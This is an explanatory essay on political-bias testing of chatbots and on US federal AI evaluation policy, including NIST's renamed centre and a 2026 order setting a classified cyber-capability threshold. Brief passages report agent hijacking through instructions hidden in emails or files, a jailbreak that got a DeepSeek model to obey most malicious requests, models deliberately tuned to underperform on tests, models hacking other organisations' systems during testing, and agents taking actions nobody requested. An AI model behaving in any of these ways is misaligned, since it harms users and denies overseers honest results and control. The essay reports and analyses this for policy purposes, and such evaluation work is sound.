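Early researchers often gave language models political questionnaires with multiple-choice answers, although few people use chatbots this way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed the weakness of this method. Models gave different answers when they could respond freely, and small changes in wording could also change the result.

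OpenAI and Anthropic therefore built tests from more ordinary requests. OpenAI described its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| What varies | The slant of the question, in five steps from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | The side that the user asks the model to take |
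| What the grader examines | One answer at a time | Both answers in a pair |
| Who grades | A language model | A language model |
| Main score | 0 for an objective answer, up to 1 for a very biased one | Share of pairs that are even-handed |

An invented example shows the procedure for OpenAI's test. The tester takes a topic such as the minimum wage and writes five questions. The neutral one asks what happens when it rises. The most liberal asks why greedy employers want workers to starve, and the most conservative asks why the left wants to destroy small businesses. The grader then looks for five faults in each answer:

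- dismissing the user's point of view
- repeating and amplifying the user's charged language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the question calls for more
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions distorted the answers more than strongly conservative ones did. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

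The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If 1% of requests were political, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%.

In Anthropic's test, a tester might ask for one essay arguing that voter identification laws protect elections and another arguing that they keep people from voting. The pair fails if the first essay has three developed paragraphs and the second has two sentences and a warning. A model that refused both requests would be treating both sides equally, so Anthropic counts refusals separately, much as the Chinese standard does. Anthropic also checks whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

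Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The two Claude models differed much more on a separate measure of how often they acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, a difference that a buyer who saw only the even-handedness scores would have missed.

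Each company wrote its own test, so it could choose one that suits its products. Anthropic's results offer some reassurance, since two competitors scored higher, and it published its prompts and grading instructions for others to use. It also had GPT-5 repeat the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text may share a slant that their grading misses.

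Asking people to judge the answers avoids that problem. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants found the answers less slanted. These results support the administration's belief that there was a problem to fix. But the study measures perceived slant, and readers may see slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

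### What counts as neutral

To measure slant, a tester has to decide what an unslanted answer would be. Suppose 70% of voters and 30% of economists support a cap on rents. A chatbot could give each side equal space, follow public opinion, or follow the economists, and each approach is neutral by its own standard but slanted by the other two.

The method of averaging can also change which chatbot appears more biased. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is extreme, one chatbot might lean left by 0.4 on half the topics and right by 0.4 on the rest, while another leans left by 0.1 on every topic. If the tester counts direction, the first chatbot averages 0 because its leans cancel out, and the second averages 0.1. If the tester averages only the size of the leans, the first scores 0.4 and the second still scores 0.1. If an agency set a limit without specifying the calculation, the first chatbot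 could pass or fail depending on the method the tester chose.

The order's two principles can also conflict. A paired test might ask a model to argue that a vaccine is dangerous and then that it is safe. If the evidence favours one side, a truthful model should not answer both requests with equal conviction, so the test would count truthfulness as bias. Testers can limit pairs to questions of value, but politicians often disagree about which questions those are.

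Jillian Fisher and colleagues conclude in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that developers can only approximate neutrality. The policy can still work, because an approximate standard can catch a chatbot that writes for one party and refuses to write for the other. But a single required score is hard to defend when neutrality can only be approximated, which may be one reason OMB did not set one.

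The administration's best argument is that the government is acting as a buyer. Officials who use a chatbot to summarise public comments or draft advice should not receive a disguised political opinion, and taxpayers of every party pay for the tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied in August 2025 that the policy pressured companies to adopt the government's views, and that abandoning efforts to reduce racial and gender bias would make models less accurate. The objection has some force because the order condemns one ideology by name and none from the other side. Companies also usually sell nearly the same model to everyone, so terms written for federal offices could change what the public receives.

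### From the AI Safety Institute to a centre for standards

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its mission shifted towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their language, but left legal definitions unchanged for the time being. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

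The Center continued to test models despite its name changes. Agreements with leading developers let its staff examine models before and after release and try to break their safeguards without violating the companies' terms of service. The Center shares its test results confidentially. It also leads a group of federal agencies that assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

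The Center has published more about Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan called for. It released an evaluation of DeepSeek at the end of September 2025. When the Center used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that the Center considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

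That last result is a federal agency's numerical measure of political bias, although it has no pass mark. The Center could produce it because the government was willing to decide which official Chinese claims were misleading. To apply the same method to American politics, the Center would need an official list of misleading partisan claims, and the party out of power would surely reject that list.

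Another set of tests deals with hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. The Center built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An automated system then tries many attacks and repeatedly varies the most successful ones to measure how much effort it takes to defeat each model. According to NIST, ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt in this way. A model could therefore meet a standard based on a fixed list of attacks even if an adaptive attacker would soon defeat it.

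### Guidance on how to test

The Center's guidance covers how to conduct evaluations but does not specify what result a system must achieve. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, that is meant to make test results valid, transparent and reproducible. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. Companion documents cover statistics and the monitoring of systems already in use.

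The statistical guidance is directly relevant to claims about bias. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy that need different calculations: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is the likely performance on the wider population of similar questions.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. If the 1,350 pairs of prompts were independent, that gap would be nearly five standard errors, far too large to be luck. But the pairs cover only 150 topics, with nine kinds of task for each. If a model that does badly on one task about abortion tends to do badly on all nine, the test is closer to a sample of 150, and the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. A different choice of topics might then have removed it. Comparing the models topic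 by topic could give a more precise answer, because both had the same prompts.

NIST recommends a statistical model that can handle this structure, the generalised linear mixed model. It separates how difficult each question is from how well each system performs, which gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. A procurement officer comparing two vendors' bias scores would need such an estimate to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

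Statistics cannot show whether a test measures the right thing. Using arrests to measure crime raised the same problem. NIST has also asked for advice on this problem. Political neutrality is especially hard to test because people disagree about what it means.

In July 2026 NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data NIST has not released, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Developers cannot train a model on the test questions, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. On 24 November, NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system's help than without it. It matters both for productivity and for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

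The Center has also addressed accidents during testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, verifying containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government.

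### The June 2026 order and its secret threshold

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the most capable models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

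Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it ahead of the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not create any mandatory licensing or permit requirement.

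The threshold only marks which models the government would like to see before release. A model that crosses it has not failed, and the order doesn't provide for the government to forbid its release.

| Part of the scheme | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and the scoring |
| Threshold | One exists, and the NSA director applies it | Its value and how officials chose it |
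| Results | The government may share them with developers and researchers | Any regular public report |
| Early access | It lasts up to 30 days and is voluntary | The text of the framework |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | The criteria |

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, its metrics or its starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still refusing to release information in early November (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

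The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain methods that criminals could copy, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to perform badly on them and stay below the threshold. These reasons apply more to the tasks than to the method. NIST keeps the questions on its evaluation platform private but publishes which abilities it grades, and the government could similarly publish how it calculates the score and checks for errors. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems by risk are public.

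Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable", citing reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more limited change that keeps the benchmark classified. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra time for these assessments would be difficult to fit into a 30-day window, but the proposal answers the case for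 secrecy better than full publication would.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) questions whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. These actions give developers a strong reason to offer early access, whatever the order says about licensing.
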